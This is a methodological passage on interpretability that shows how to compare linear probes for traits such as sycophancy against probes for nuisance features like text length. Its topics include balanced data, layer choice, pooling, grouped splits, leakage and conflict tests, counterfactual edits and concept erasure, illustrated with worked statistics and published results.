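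The depth labels came from a parser, and a manual check of 200 sentences found that 84% of the labels were correct. A probe that read the true depth perfectly would score about 84% against these labels. So a nuisance probe can score below a trait probe because its labels contain more errors.

Even careful syntax labels are still confounded with sentence length and the distance between words. In *Probing Tasks Under Pressure*, Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2021) used probes to predict 77 grammatical features of Italian sentences, then shuffled each feature's values among sentences of equal length. This shuffling preserves only the feature's relation to length. The probes did far better on the true values, but the gap was smallest for features of the parse tree, which depend most on length. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested probes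 that recover which words depend on each other. Placing the subject three words from its verb lowered their accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

How hard it is to classify sentence form depends on the wording. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, separated yes/no questions from questions such as "who" and "when" in seven languages. In English, a linear classifier that counted word pieces scored 83.6%, while the best probe scored 97.3%. In Arabic, which can mark yes/no questions with a particle, the best classifier on word pieces scored 97.4%, while the best probe scored 85.7%.

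### Separating the nuisance from the trait

In the earlier example, only 10% of the replies went against the correlation between length and sycophancy. To remove the correlation from 1,000 such replies, the researcher can keep 50 from each of the four combinations of length and sycophancy, which leaves 200. It is usually better to write new short flattering replies and long candid ones.

The balanced set changes what a score can mean, because a classifier that reads only length falls from 90% accuracy to 50%.

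When length varies continuously, researchers can use histogram matching. They sort the texts from both classes into length bins, then keep the same number from each class within each bin. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used this method to match casual user prompts to benchmark questions.

Sometimes the same activations can be used to train probes for both labels. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) used prompts that list twenty objects and the box that holds each one. One probe predicted an entry's place in the list and another predicted the object, both from the activation at the box's letter. The objects appeared in random order, so neither label helped to predict the other. However, there were 20 places and 82 objects, so guessing gives 5% accuracy for place and about 1.2% for object. If a trait has two equally common classes, the nuisance should too.

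### Giving both probes the same chances

The trait probe and the nuisance probe should use the same model, pooling, fitting method and sample size. Their penalty $\lambda$ on large weights should also come from the same search over the same values, using only training data.

Unequal sample sizes can make a test report a difference that doesn't exist. Braun's test compares a probe's accuracy with a baseline from a second set of texts. In one simulation without contamination, the test falsely reported contamination 6.7% of the time when the probe and baseline used the same number of texts, and 21.7% of the time when the baseline used half as many. A second simulation did not show this increase.

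The number of input features also matters. In another of Braun's simulations, the probe used activations with 96 dimensions, and a separate classifier used surface features of the text. Comparing their accuracy gave false alarms in 3% of runs when the text classifier had 96 features, and in 98.8% when it had 1,200. With the same number of examples, the larger classifier learned less well, which made the probe look better. A nuisance control probe avoids this problem because it takes the same activations as input as the trait probe does.

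Layer selection is harder to match. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted probes at all 80 layers of a model for each of its datasets and kept the best. If 80 probes all had a true accuracy of 0.80 and each measurement had an independent random error of about 0.02, the best would score about 0.85 on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but it can still be substantial. Noël reanalysed published scores for 15 models and estimated that choosing the best layer would by itself produce a median of 30% of the reported AUROC's distance from 0.5.

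Choosing the layer where the trait probe does best gives that probe an advantage. A nuisance probe fitted only at that layer doesn't get the same advantage, and the nuisance may be easier to read at another layer. In Kokot and Poelman's 12-layer model, probes did best at layer 5 for token count and layer 2 for tree depth. A researcher can report two comparisons, one with both probes at the trait's best layer and one with each probe at its own best layer. The researcher should choose the layers using a validation set separate from the test set.

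### Matching the difficulty

Trait datasets often contrast clear cases. The method for extracting persona vectors, for example, uses opposite system prompts and discards answers that don't show the intended trait. Classifying replies by a median split on length is much harder, because a reply of 99 tokens may fall in one class and a reply of 101 in the other.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Assume that length follows a bell curve, that the length probe's score does too, and that the two have a correlation of $\rho$. With a median split, the probe's accuracy is

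$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ this gives 86%. If we keep only the longest and shortest quarters of the replies, the same probe on the same model, with the same cut-off, classifies about 98% of them correctly.

If a judge has scored each reply's sycophancy from 0 to 100, the researcher can define the sycophancy and length labels with the same percentiles, such as the top and bottom quarters. Without such scores, the researcher can report the length probe's accuracy for several splits, from longer half against shorter half to longest quarter against shortest quarter. This doesn't work for sentence form, which is a category and has no middle range to remove. No known procedure makes two properties exactly equally hard to probe, so a gap of a few points between a trait probe and a nuisance probe means little.

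### Position and pooling

In a text of 180 tokens, the last token is the 180th. If that token's activation encodes its position, a last-token probe can read the text's length directly from the activation.

Llama and many other models can tell position 50 from position 100, even though their rotary position embeddings make attention depend on the distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) explains that this is possible because tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself while the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens. In *LARFT* (2026), the length of a finished response could be read from its last token even in shallow layers. At the first token, before the model had written the rest of the response, the length could be read only from around layer 10.

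Models that attend in both directions lack this source of position information. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes on such a model with rotary embeddings explained only 6% to 32% of the variation in position, depending on the layer. But most trait probes are for chat models, where an accurate length probe may have detected only the position of the last token. Putting neutral text of varying length before the prompt would help separate prompt length from position.

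Averaging over tokens doesn't remove length either. Suppose that every text includes the same $k$ template tokens with average activation $t$, and that its other tokens have average activation $c$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the pooled activation is

$$\bar h = \frac{k}{T}\,t + \Big(1 - \frac{k}{T}\Big)\,c$$

If ten of a text's tokens come from a template, they make up half of the average activation in a 20-token text and 5% in a 200-token text. A probe can therefore detect length from the template's share of the average, even if no single activation encodes its token's position.

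Whether a trait probe works can depend on the pooling method. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), last-token probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance beyond the first few layers, so the study also reports averages over all prompt tokens for that model. Rewriting all replies to fit one template may raise a probe's AUROC when activations are averaged over the whole reply but lower it when they are averaged over the last four tokens. A comparison between a trait and a nuisance therefore holds only for the pooling method used, and it is worth repeating with another.

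### Keeping paraphrases together

If paraphrases of one prompt appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can pass the test by recognising the prompt, as with the repeated deception scenarios described earlier. The size of this effect varies greatly. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested ways to detect wrong answers to questions about scientists. A nonlinear probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random, but 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept in the same set. Another method fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which detected corrupted reasoning in five models, keeping all versions of each problem in the same set changed the AUROC by at most 0.003.

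A careless split can also lower accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe had learned the opposite label for a nearly identical text. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping both texts of each pair in the same set raised it to 0.56.

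Four paraphrases of a sycophantic exchange have the same trait label, but some may be long and others short. Splitting them randomly between the training and test sets would help the sycophancy probe and might hurt the length probe, so sycophancy would seem easier to read than length only because of the split. To prevent this, the researcher keeps all paraphrases of a prompt in the same set and uses the same split for both probes.

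### Sampling error and ceilings

An accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent test prompts has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 0.80 on 400 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400} = 0.02$, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.84.

Paraphrases make the true uncertainty larger. If the 400 prompts are 100 sets of four paraphrases, a probe that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. If errors within each set of $m$ prompts have correlation $c$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)c}$. With $m = 4$ and $c = 0.5$, it rises from 0.02 to about 0.032. Another way to estimate the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the old one, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) draws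 whole questions instead of single answers, because answers to the same question are not independent.

These methods treat the fitted probe as fixed, although a different training sample would have produced a different probe. In Braun's simulations, a bootstrap with a fixed probe gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of runs, compared with at most 2.5% for a method that refitted the probe each time. *Shifting Mechanisms* drew new training and test prompts eight times, refitted the probes each time and reported the spread.

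Accuracies close to 1 are hard to compare. On 400 prompts, accuracies of 0.990 and 0.995 correspond to four errors and two errors. A trait may be much easier to read than a nuisance feature, but the accuracies will barely differ if both probes are almost perfect. The researcher can make both tasks harder by using fewer training examples or less extreme contrasts, until the accuracies are low enough for a difference to show.

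### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has 400 independent held-out prompts, balanced so that neither length nor sentence form predicts sycophancy. Each probe distinguishes two equally common classes.

| Probe | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.91 | 0.014 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.012 |
| Sentence form | 0.90 | 0.015 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.025 |

The length probe scores 0.03 higher than the sycophancy probe. If their errors are independent, this difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.014^2 + 0.012^2}$, or about 0.02, so the data don't show which label is easier to read. They also don't show any difference between sycophancy and sentence form in how easy they are to read.

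A linear probe can clearly read sycophancy from these activations, but it can read length and sentence form about equally well. The score of 0.91 is therefore no evidence that sycophancy has a special role in the model. If that score proved that the model monitors its own sycophancy, the similar score for sentence form would prove that it monitors whether each prompt is a question.

The length probe's 0.94 doesn't refute the sycophancy probe, because networks encode length whether or not a trait probe uses it. Conneau and colleagues found that a probe on an untrained network with random weights sorted sentences into the six length bins with 90.3% accuracy. Because the test prompts are balanced, a sycophancy probe that detected only length would score about 0.50. Length may still shift the probe's scores, and measuring that shift requires prompts that differ in length but not in sycophancy.

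If the length and sentence-form probes had instead scored 0.56 and 0.54, the result would support the sycophancy probe. Sycophancy would be easier to read than either nuisance feature, assuming the labels were similarly difficult. A linear probe trained to find length would barely find it, so the linear sycophancy probe would have little length information to use. The result still wouldn't test whether the sycophancy probe relies on topic or format.

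A nuisance probe can also help explain a failure. If the sycophancy probe scores 0.52 and the length probe scores 0.94, the activations and the code are probably fine, and the researcher can conclude that a linear probe doesn't find sycophancy at this layer with this pooling. If both probes fail, the code may be at fault. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports that a probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.534 when the code inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Removing the extra marker changed both the selected layer and the AUROC.

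Control probes trained on random labels are read differently, because they should score near chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), they scored 0.498 to 0.502 on a task where the real probes reached nearly 1.000. A high score would mean that the probe had memorised labels or that information had leaked into the test set. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found such a leak when its control probes scored close to 1.0 on comparisons designed to be uninformative. Nearly identical activations had ended up in both the training and test sets.

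Nuisance labels describe real properties, so there is no particular accuracy a probe should reach on them. For the same reason, it makes little sense to subtract nuisance accuracy from trait accuracy, as selectivity does with accuracy on random labels. In the example, the difference would be −0.03 for a probe that works well.

### Comparing the directions

A researcher can also ask whether the sycophancy probe and the length probe point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

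$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.

A cosine near zero is unremarkable in a high-dimensional space, because two random directions there are almost at right angles. If we rotate the coordinates so that the second vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/d$ on average, and the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For $d = 4{,}096$, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension.

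*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes for six properties in five models and found a mean absolute cosine below 0.06 in every model, which it takes as confirmation that the six are structurally independent. But its largest cosine was 0.25, which in 4,096 dimensions would be 16 times the typical chance value. Difference-of-means directions from the same data also looked much less independent, since a single direction accounted for 68% to 97% of their variance. The trained probes may have cancelled out this shared part, just as logistic regression can tilt a direction away from a nuisance.

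Two probes' scores can be correlated even when the cosine between their directions is exactly zero. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and one probe's score is $x$ while the other's is $y$. The probes' directions are at right angles, but if $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, so do the two scores.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that takes this into account:

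$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which shows how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The result equals the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Ying and colleagues used this measure to predict how well a truth probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 56%.

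They also found that their 8,192-dimensional activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. If probe directions mostly stay within those 100 dimensions, random pairs will typically have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, not $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$. Repeatedly shuffling the labels, refitting both probes and recording their cosine gives a chance level that suits the data.

A second reference point is the cosine between two probes for the same trait. Noël built directions for test awareness from several wordings that told a model it was being tested or used normally. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.3749. With last-token activations, the figures were 0.9835 and 0.3520. Since two directions for the same trait can have a cosine of only 0.37, a cosine of 0.3 between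 a trait direction and a length direction is little evidence that the trait and length are separate.

High cosines can also mislead, as with the probes fitted on replies in which length and sycophancy were correlated. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where properties that often appear together, such as beards and moustaches, can get similar directions. The researcher should therefore fit the two probes on balanced data before comparing them.

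### Result patterns and their readings

The table assumes a single model, balanced data, grouped splits and labels of similar difficulty.

| Result | Permitted reading | Reading to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and nuisance high, random labels near chance | The activations make several properties easy to read, including the trait | The trait has a special place in the model, or the trait probe detects only the nuisance |
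| Trait high, nuisance near chance | The trait is easier to read, and the probe is unlikely to rely on this nuisance | The probe relies on no nuisance at all |
| Trait near chance, nuisance high | A linear probe doesn't find the trait at this layer with this pooling | The model doesn't represent the trait |
| Trait and nuisance both near chance | The code, the labels or the choice of layer may be at fault | The model represents neither property |
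| Random labels well above chance | The probe has memorised labels, or test information has leaked | Any conclusion about the trait before fixing the fault |
| Trait and nuisance both close to 1 | Both are easy to read, and the test can't rank them | They are equally easy to read |
| Cosine near zero, scores correlated | The directions differ, but the scores share information | The probes measure independent properties |
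| Cosine well above the chance level | The directions overlap | The two probes measure the same property |

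## How can one measure a trait probe's dependence on a nuisance?

To measure how much a sycophancy probe depends on reply length, a researcher has to examine that probe's own scores, because even an accurate length probe doesn't show whether those scores rise when a reply gets longer. The four main ways to do this are predicting length from the score among replies with the same trait label, testing the probe on replies where the usual correlation between length and sycophancy is reversed, editing replies so that only their length changes, and removing length information before refitting the probe.

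### Predicting the nuisance from the trait score

It might seem enough to check whether the sycophancy score predicts length, but this test fails when the two are correlated. If 90% of sycophantic replies are long and 90% of candid ones are short, even a perfect sycophancy score predicts length with an AUROC of 0.90. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general formula. For a binary trait $T$ and a binary nuisance $N$, a perfect trait score predicts the nuisance with

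$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}, \qquad \beta = P(T=1 \mid N=1) - P(T=1 \mid N=0)$$

In the paper's main example, about 88% of chest X-rays with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Someone who knew only whether the lung had collapsed could therefore predict the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89.

The solution is to hold the trait fixed. The researcher takes only the candid replies and measures how well the sycophancy score separates long from short ones, then does the same for the sycophantic replies. Klein averages the two distances from chance:

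$$|\text{LEAK}| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \big|\,\text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T=t) - 0.5\,\big|$$

The result is 0 when the score can't rank replies by length in either class and 0.5 when it ranks them perfectly in both. In the earlier example with the direction $a + 0.8\,b$, every long reply outscored every short one in the same class, so the leakage is 0.5. A score that follows only the trait has a leakage of 0.

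He and colleagues use a weighted average of the two AUROCs without taking absolute values, so deviations from 0.5 in opposite directions can cancel. For example, with equal weights, AUROCs of 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in the other average to 0.5. They also advise checking each class separately.

Leakage depends on noise as well as on how far the nuisance moves the score. Suppose the score is $T + 0.2\,N$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its AUROC for length within each class is $\Phi\big(0.2/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is 0.92 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.61 for $\sigma = 0.5$, though in both cases extra length moves the score by a fifth of the gap between the classes.

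A significance test can help separate leakage from sampling error. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes a partial confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that a model's predictions don't depend on the confounder once the true target is known. In models trained on brain scans from 1,865 people, the test found previously unreported confounders and showed that established corrections had failed in several cases.

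Leakage can also occur when the probe is valid. A yes-or-no label doesn't record differences of degree, and long sycophantic replies may contain more flattery than short ones. A valid sycophancy score would then predict length among the sycophantic replies.

### Testing on examples where trait and nuisance disagree

A binary trait and a binary nuisance divide the replies into four cells:

| | Long | Short |
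|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Follows the correlation | Conflict |
| Candid | Conflict | Follows the correlation |

For a conflict test, Klein measures the probe's AUROC for the trait on only the two conflict cells. When a share $r = 0.9$ of each class follows the correlation, only 1% of the pairs that the ordinary AUROC compares have one reply from each conflict cell, so errors on those pairs barely lower that AUROC.

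A conflict AUROC below 0.5 means that long candid replies usually score above short sycophantic ones, so the nuisance outweighs the trait. A high value is harder to interpret, because the score $s = -N$, which rewards short replies and ignores sycophancy, also ranks every conflict pair correctly. That score would have an AUROC of only 0.10 on the correlated data, so readers need both the conflict AUROC and the correlated-data AUROC to interpret a probe.

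A harsher version trains the probe only on long sycophantic and short candid replies, then tests it on the two conflict cells. Nothing in the training data favours sycophancy over length as the explanation of the labels. In the additive model $h = Ta + Nb + \varepsilon$, the difference-of-means probe has the direction $w = a + b$. Leaving out the noise, it gives the conflict replies these scores:

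$$\text{short sycophantic: } w \cdot a = \lVert a \rVert^2 + a \cdot b, \qquad \text{long candid: } w \cdot b = \lVert b \rVert^2 + a \cdot b$$

The difference is $\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$, so the reply with the property that changes the activations more gets the higher score. If $a$ has length 1, $b$ has length 2, and the two are perpendicular, the short sycophantic reply scores 1 and the long candid one scores 4. The probe therefore ranks a conspicuous nuisance above a subtle trait here, even if the model represents the trait clearly.

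Adding an equal number of long candid replies to the training set changes the direction to $a + 0.5\,b$, which brings the two scores to 1 and 2. When all four cells have equal numbers, the direction is $a$. A failed conflict test is therefore evidence about this probe and its training data. The researcher can still find out whether the trait is readable by training another probe on balanced data. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses this approach on image and text classifiers. It retrains only the last layer, on data without the misleading correlation, to measure how much the earlier layers encode about the intended feature.

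### Editing only the nuisance

Long and short replies in the same class may also differ in topic or tone. Editing gives a more direct test, because it compares a reply with a version of itself. For each text $x_i$, the researcher writes a version $x_i'$ in which the nuisance has flipped and the trait has not, runs both through the model and compares the probe's scores. Klein defines nuisance sensitivity as

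$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean of } d_i\,\big[s(x_i') - s(x_i)\big]}{\text{mean score for } T=1 \;-\; \text{mean score for } T=0}$$

The sign $d_i$ is +1 if the edit moves the nuisance towards the value that accompanied the trait in training, and −1 if the edit moves it the other way. The denominator comes from data in which trait and nuisance are uncorrelated. A value of 0 means the edits cause no net shift in the score, and 1 means they shift it by the average gap between the trait's two classes. For the direction $a + 0.8\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the value is 0.8.

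Positive and negative changes can cancel in this mean. If an edit raises half the scores by 0.5 and lowers the rest by 0.5, $\text{CF}_N$ is zero even though every score has changed. Klein therefore also reports the mean absolute change, but any rewording changes scores a little, so that figure needs a baseline. Placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, provide one because they should change neither the trait nor the nuisance.

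The edits need checking too. In product reviews, a language model changed "Would recommend" to "I would recommend" to add a first-person reference, and "doesn't work" to "fails" to remove a negation. Two judge models then compared the original with the edited text, without being told which was which or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both rated the trait as the same, the text as equally fluent and everything else of importance as unchanged. For product reviews, both also had to rate the opinion as equally strong, and a word list confirmed that the nuisance had flipped. Elsewhere, the judge models checked the flip.

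### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivity

Klein applied these measures to four pairs of trait and nuisance. In the restaurant reviews of the CEBaB dataset, the trait was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. Human writers had already produced the edited versions of these reviews. In the BiasBios dataset, the trait was whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was the person's gender. The other two pairs came from short Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the trait and either negation or first-person wording as the nuisance.

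The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each model and pair, Klein fitted 70 standard probes at seven depths, using difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares, all on activations averaged over the text. In the main condition, trait and nuisance matched in 90% of the training texts. The table includes only probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, meaning that the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC was within 0.01 of zero.

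| Trait and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen) | Equivalent probes (Qwen) | Nuisance sensitivity (Qwen) | Nuisance sensitivity (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

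At the top of the first range, rewriting only the comments about the food moved the "service" score by 83% of the gap between good and bad service. With Qwen on BiasBios, 65 of the 70 probes were equally accurate, but changing the gender moved some of their scores more than four times as far as others. Placebo edits had little effect, with median absolute changes of 0.01 to 0.06.

The same problem appeared in the conflict test on CEBaB. Among Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best ordinary AUROC, the conflict AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, so some probes that looked almost perfect did worse than chance when the reviewer liked the service and disliked the food, or the reverse. Checking that the score responds to the trait would not have revealed this, because edits to the service comments moved the score of every near-best probe by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes.

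Accuracy also doesn't reliably show which probe is less sensitive to the nuisance. Klein took the probes whose AUROC was within 0.05 of the best and ranked them by accuracy and by nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on CEBaB, where more accurate probes tended to respond less to the nuisance, to +0.38 for Gemma on BiasBios, where they tended to respond more. Many of these probes are variants of one method, so the change of sign matters more than the exact correlations.

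In the Amazon reviews, negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording occurs about equally often in both, at 66% and 68%. But when Klein built training sets in which each feature had the same 90% correlation with sentiment, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The probes had picked up a correlation between first-person wording and sentiment that existed only in their training data.

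Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the effect. Sensitivity was within 0.08 of zero for near-best probes on BiasBios and both Amazon pairs. On CEBaB it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen, but the median absolute change in individual scores was still 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits. The model's directions for service and food overlapped in this dataset, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, which balancing the data can't remove. The placebo edits were smaller than the human rewrites, so the baseline of 0.06 may be too low.

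A researcher who can't collect balanced training data can still choose among probes more carefully. Klein compared three ways to choose a probe using separate development data. All three need nuisance labels but no edited texts. The sensitivities below are for Qwen, with probes trained on correlated data.

| Trait and nuisance | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC, with erased probes added |
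|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

An erased probe is a logistic regression fitted after removing the nuisance direction from the activations. Choosing an erased probe by conflict AUROC reduced sensitivity in every setting and in both models, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average. Choosing the standard probe with the least leakage worked less well, and raised sensitivity from 0.04 to 0.07 on the negation pair.

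The edits are the weakest part of this evidence. The two judges often disagreed, and only 41% of the 210 CEBaB edits passed both. The range for near-best Qwen probes was 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and would have been 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so the comparisons between probes are more reliable than the exact values. Two other language models read a sample of accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% as faulty, usually because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength.

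Some nuisances can't be edited without changing something else in the text. Klein tried replacing references to Muslims or LGBTQ people in online comments, with toxicity as the trait. The judges rejected most of the edits because replacing the group often changed the claim being made about it. The conflict test, which needs no edits, still worked. Every near-best toxicity probe had a conflict AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that didn't mention them.

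Klein studied only linear probes, two models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one named nuisance at a time. The edits change the text, so they show what the score tracks in the input, not whether the model uses the probe's direction when it answers.

### Removing the nuisance before fitting the probe

Balancing the four cells can mean discarding most of the data, whereas regression keeps every example and subtracts an estimate of the nuisance's effect. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they decode mental states from brain scans. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) compares the two approaches in simulations and real data.

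In the simplest form of regression, the researcher predicts the activations from the nuisance and keeps the remainder, called the residual:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i - N_i\,\hat g$$

For a binary nuisance, $\hat g$ is the average activation of long replies minus that of short ones. This difference is too large when length and sycophancy are correlated, because long replies are also more often sycophantic. In the additive model, $\hat g = b + (2r-1)\,a$, and subtracting it leaves

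$$\tilde h = \big[T - (2r-1)N\big]\,a + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting $\hat g$ has removed part of the trait along with the nuisance. The difference between the average residuals of the sycophantic and candid replies is $4r(1-r)\,a$:

| Share $r$ of replies that follow the correlation | Trait difference left |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

Fitting a probe to the residuals also introduces a negative dependence on length. At $r = 0.9$, the probe's score is proportional to $T - 0.8\,N$, so making a reply longer lowers the score by 80% as much as making it sycophantic raises it. A drop in accuracy after this kind of regression therefore doesn't show how much the original probe relied on length.

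The researcher can avoid the problem by including both $T$ and $N$ in the regression and subtracting only the part assigned to $N$. The estimate for the nuisance is then $b$, because the regression compares long and short replies within each trait class. The researcher should estimate it on the training set and apply the same estimate to the test set, so that the test labels don't influence the correction. This method needs some replies that go against the correlation. At $r = 1$ there are none, so no regression can divide the shared effect between $T$ and $N$.

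Regression needs the nuisance label of every new reply. Concept erasure avoids this by changing all activations with one fixed formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the nuisance, on any convex loss, if and only if all the nuisance classes have the same average activation. Logistic loss, which most probes minimise, is convex. The method with the smallest mean squared change to the activations is

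$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the directions in which the nuisance classes differ on average, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For a binary nuisance, the formula removes a single direction.

A length probe refitted on the same data will now perform at chance, but He and colleagues point out that this holds by construction and is no evidence about new data. Deleting the direction of one trained length probe removes length less thoroughly, because a new probe may still detect it along another direction. *Refit the Probe* therefore recommends fitting a new probe to the edited activations before interpreting the result.

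Erasure has the same problem as regression on the nuisance alone. The average difference between long and short replies is $b + (2r-1)\,a$, and after erasure no linear score responds to this combination. At $r = 0.9$, any score that still responds to sycophancy must therefore respond to length with −0.8 times the strength. He and colleagues prove more generally that if trait and nuisance are correlated, no edit that preserves a linear trait signal can hide the nuisance from linear probes both overall and within each trait class.

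They tested this on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four image models, the erased attribute could still be detected among images with the same task label. In the X-ray data, the erased activations predicted the chest tube less well than the diagnosis alone did, a result that would pass a common privacy check. But the tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis.

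The solution is to erase the difference between long and short replies within each trait class. With He and colleagues' version, linear probes regained most of the main-task accuracy they had lost under ordinary erasure. Klein's erasure also uses differences within classes. With Qwen, adding this step to logistic regression reduced sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 on BiasBios and from 0.83 to 0.34 on CEBaB. On CEBaB, comments about food still moved the probe by about a third of the gap between good and bad service. That is a large response, so erasure doesn't replace testing the finished probe with edits.

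### When every example follows the correlation

Researchers often take each class of a trait from a different dataset, which gives $r = 1$. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with three classes, giving Qwen3-14B 250 questions from a different benchmark for each. LogiQA 2.0 represented deduction, which draws necessary conclusions from rules. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, represented induction, which generalises from patterns. Abduction was represented by αNLI, where the task is to choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations.

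Sahoo and colleagues found that a linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove three features from the activations: the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A new probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that format explains all of the separation between reasoning types, leaving no geometry specific to reasoning.

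The experiment can't support that conclusion. All the deductive questions come from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC and all the abductive ones from αNLI. Regressing out the source subtracts each benchmark's average activation, which is also the average for its reasoning type:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i - \mu_{\text{source}(i)} = h_i - \mu_{\text{type}(i)}$$

All three types then have an average residual of zero. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on such data. Adding option count and length to an ordinary regression doesn't change this. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so removes slightly less, but the result is nearly the same. Even if Qwen3-14B had a separate mechanism for each type of reasoning, the regression would have removed the differences between their averages, and accuracy would have fallen to about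 33%.

The source probe has the same problem. It also reached 100%, but its labels divide the questions into exactly the same groups as the reasoning labels, so the two probes had to agree. The experiment shows that this dataset can't distinguish reasoning type from source. This seriously weakens the original 100% as evidence of distinct reasoning representations, but it doesn't show that such representations are absent.

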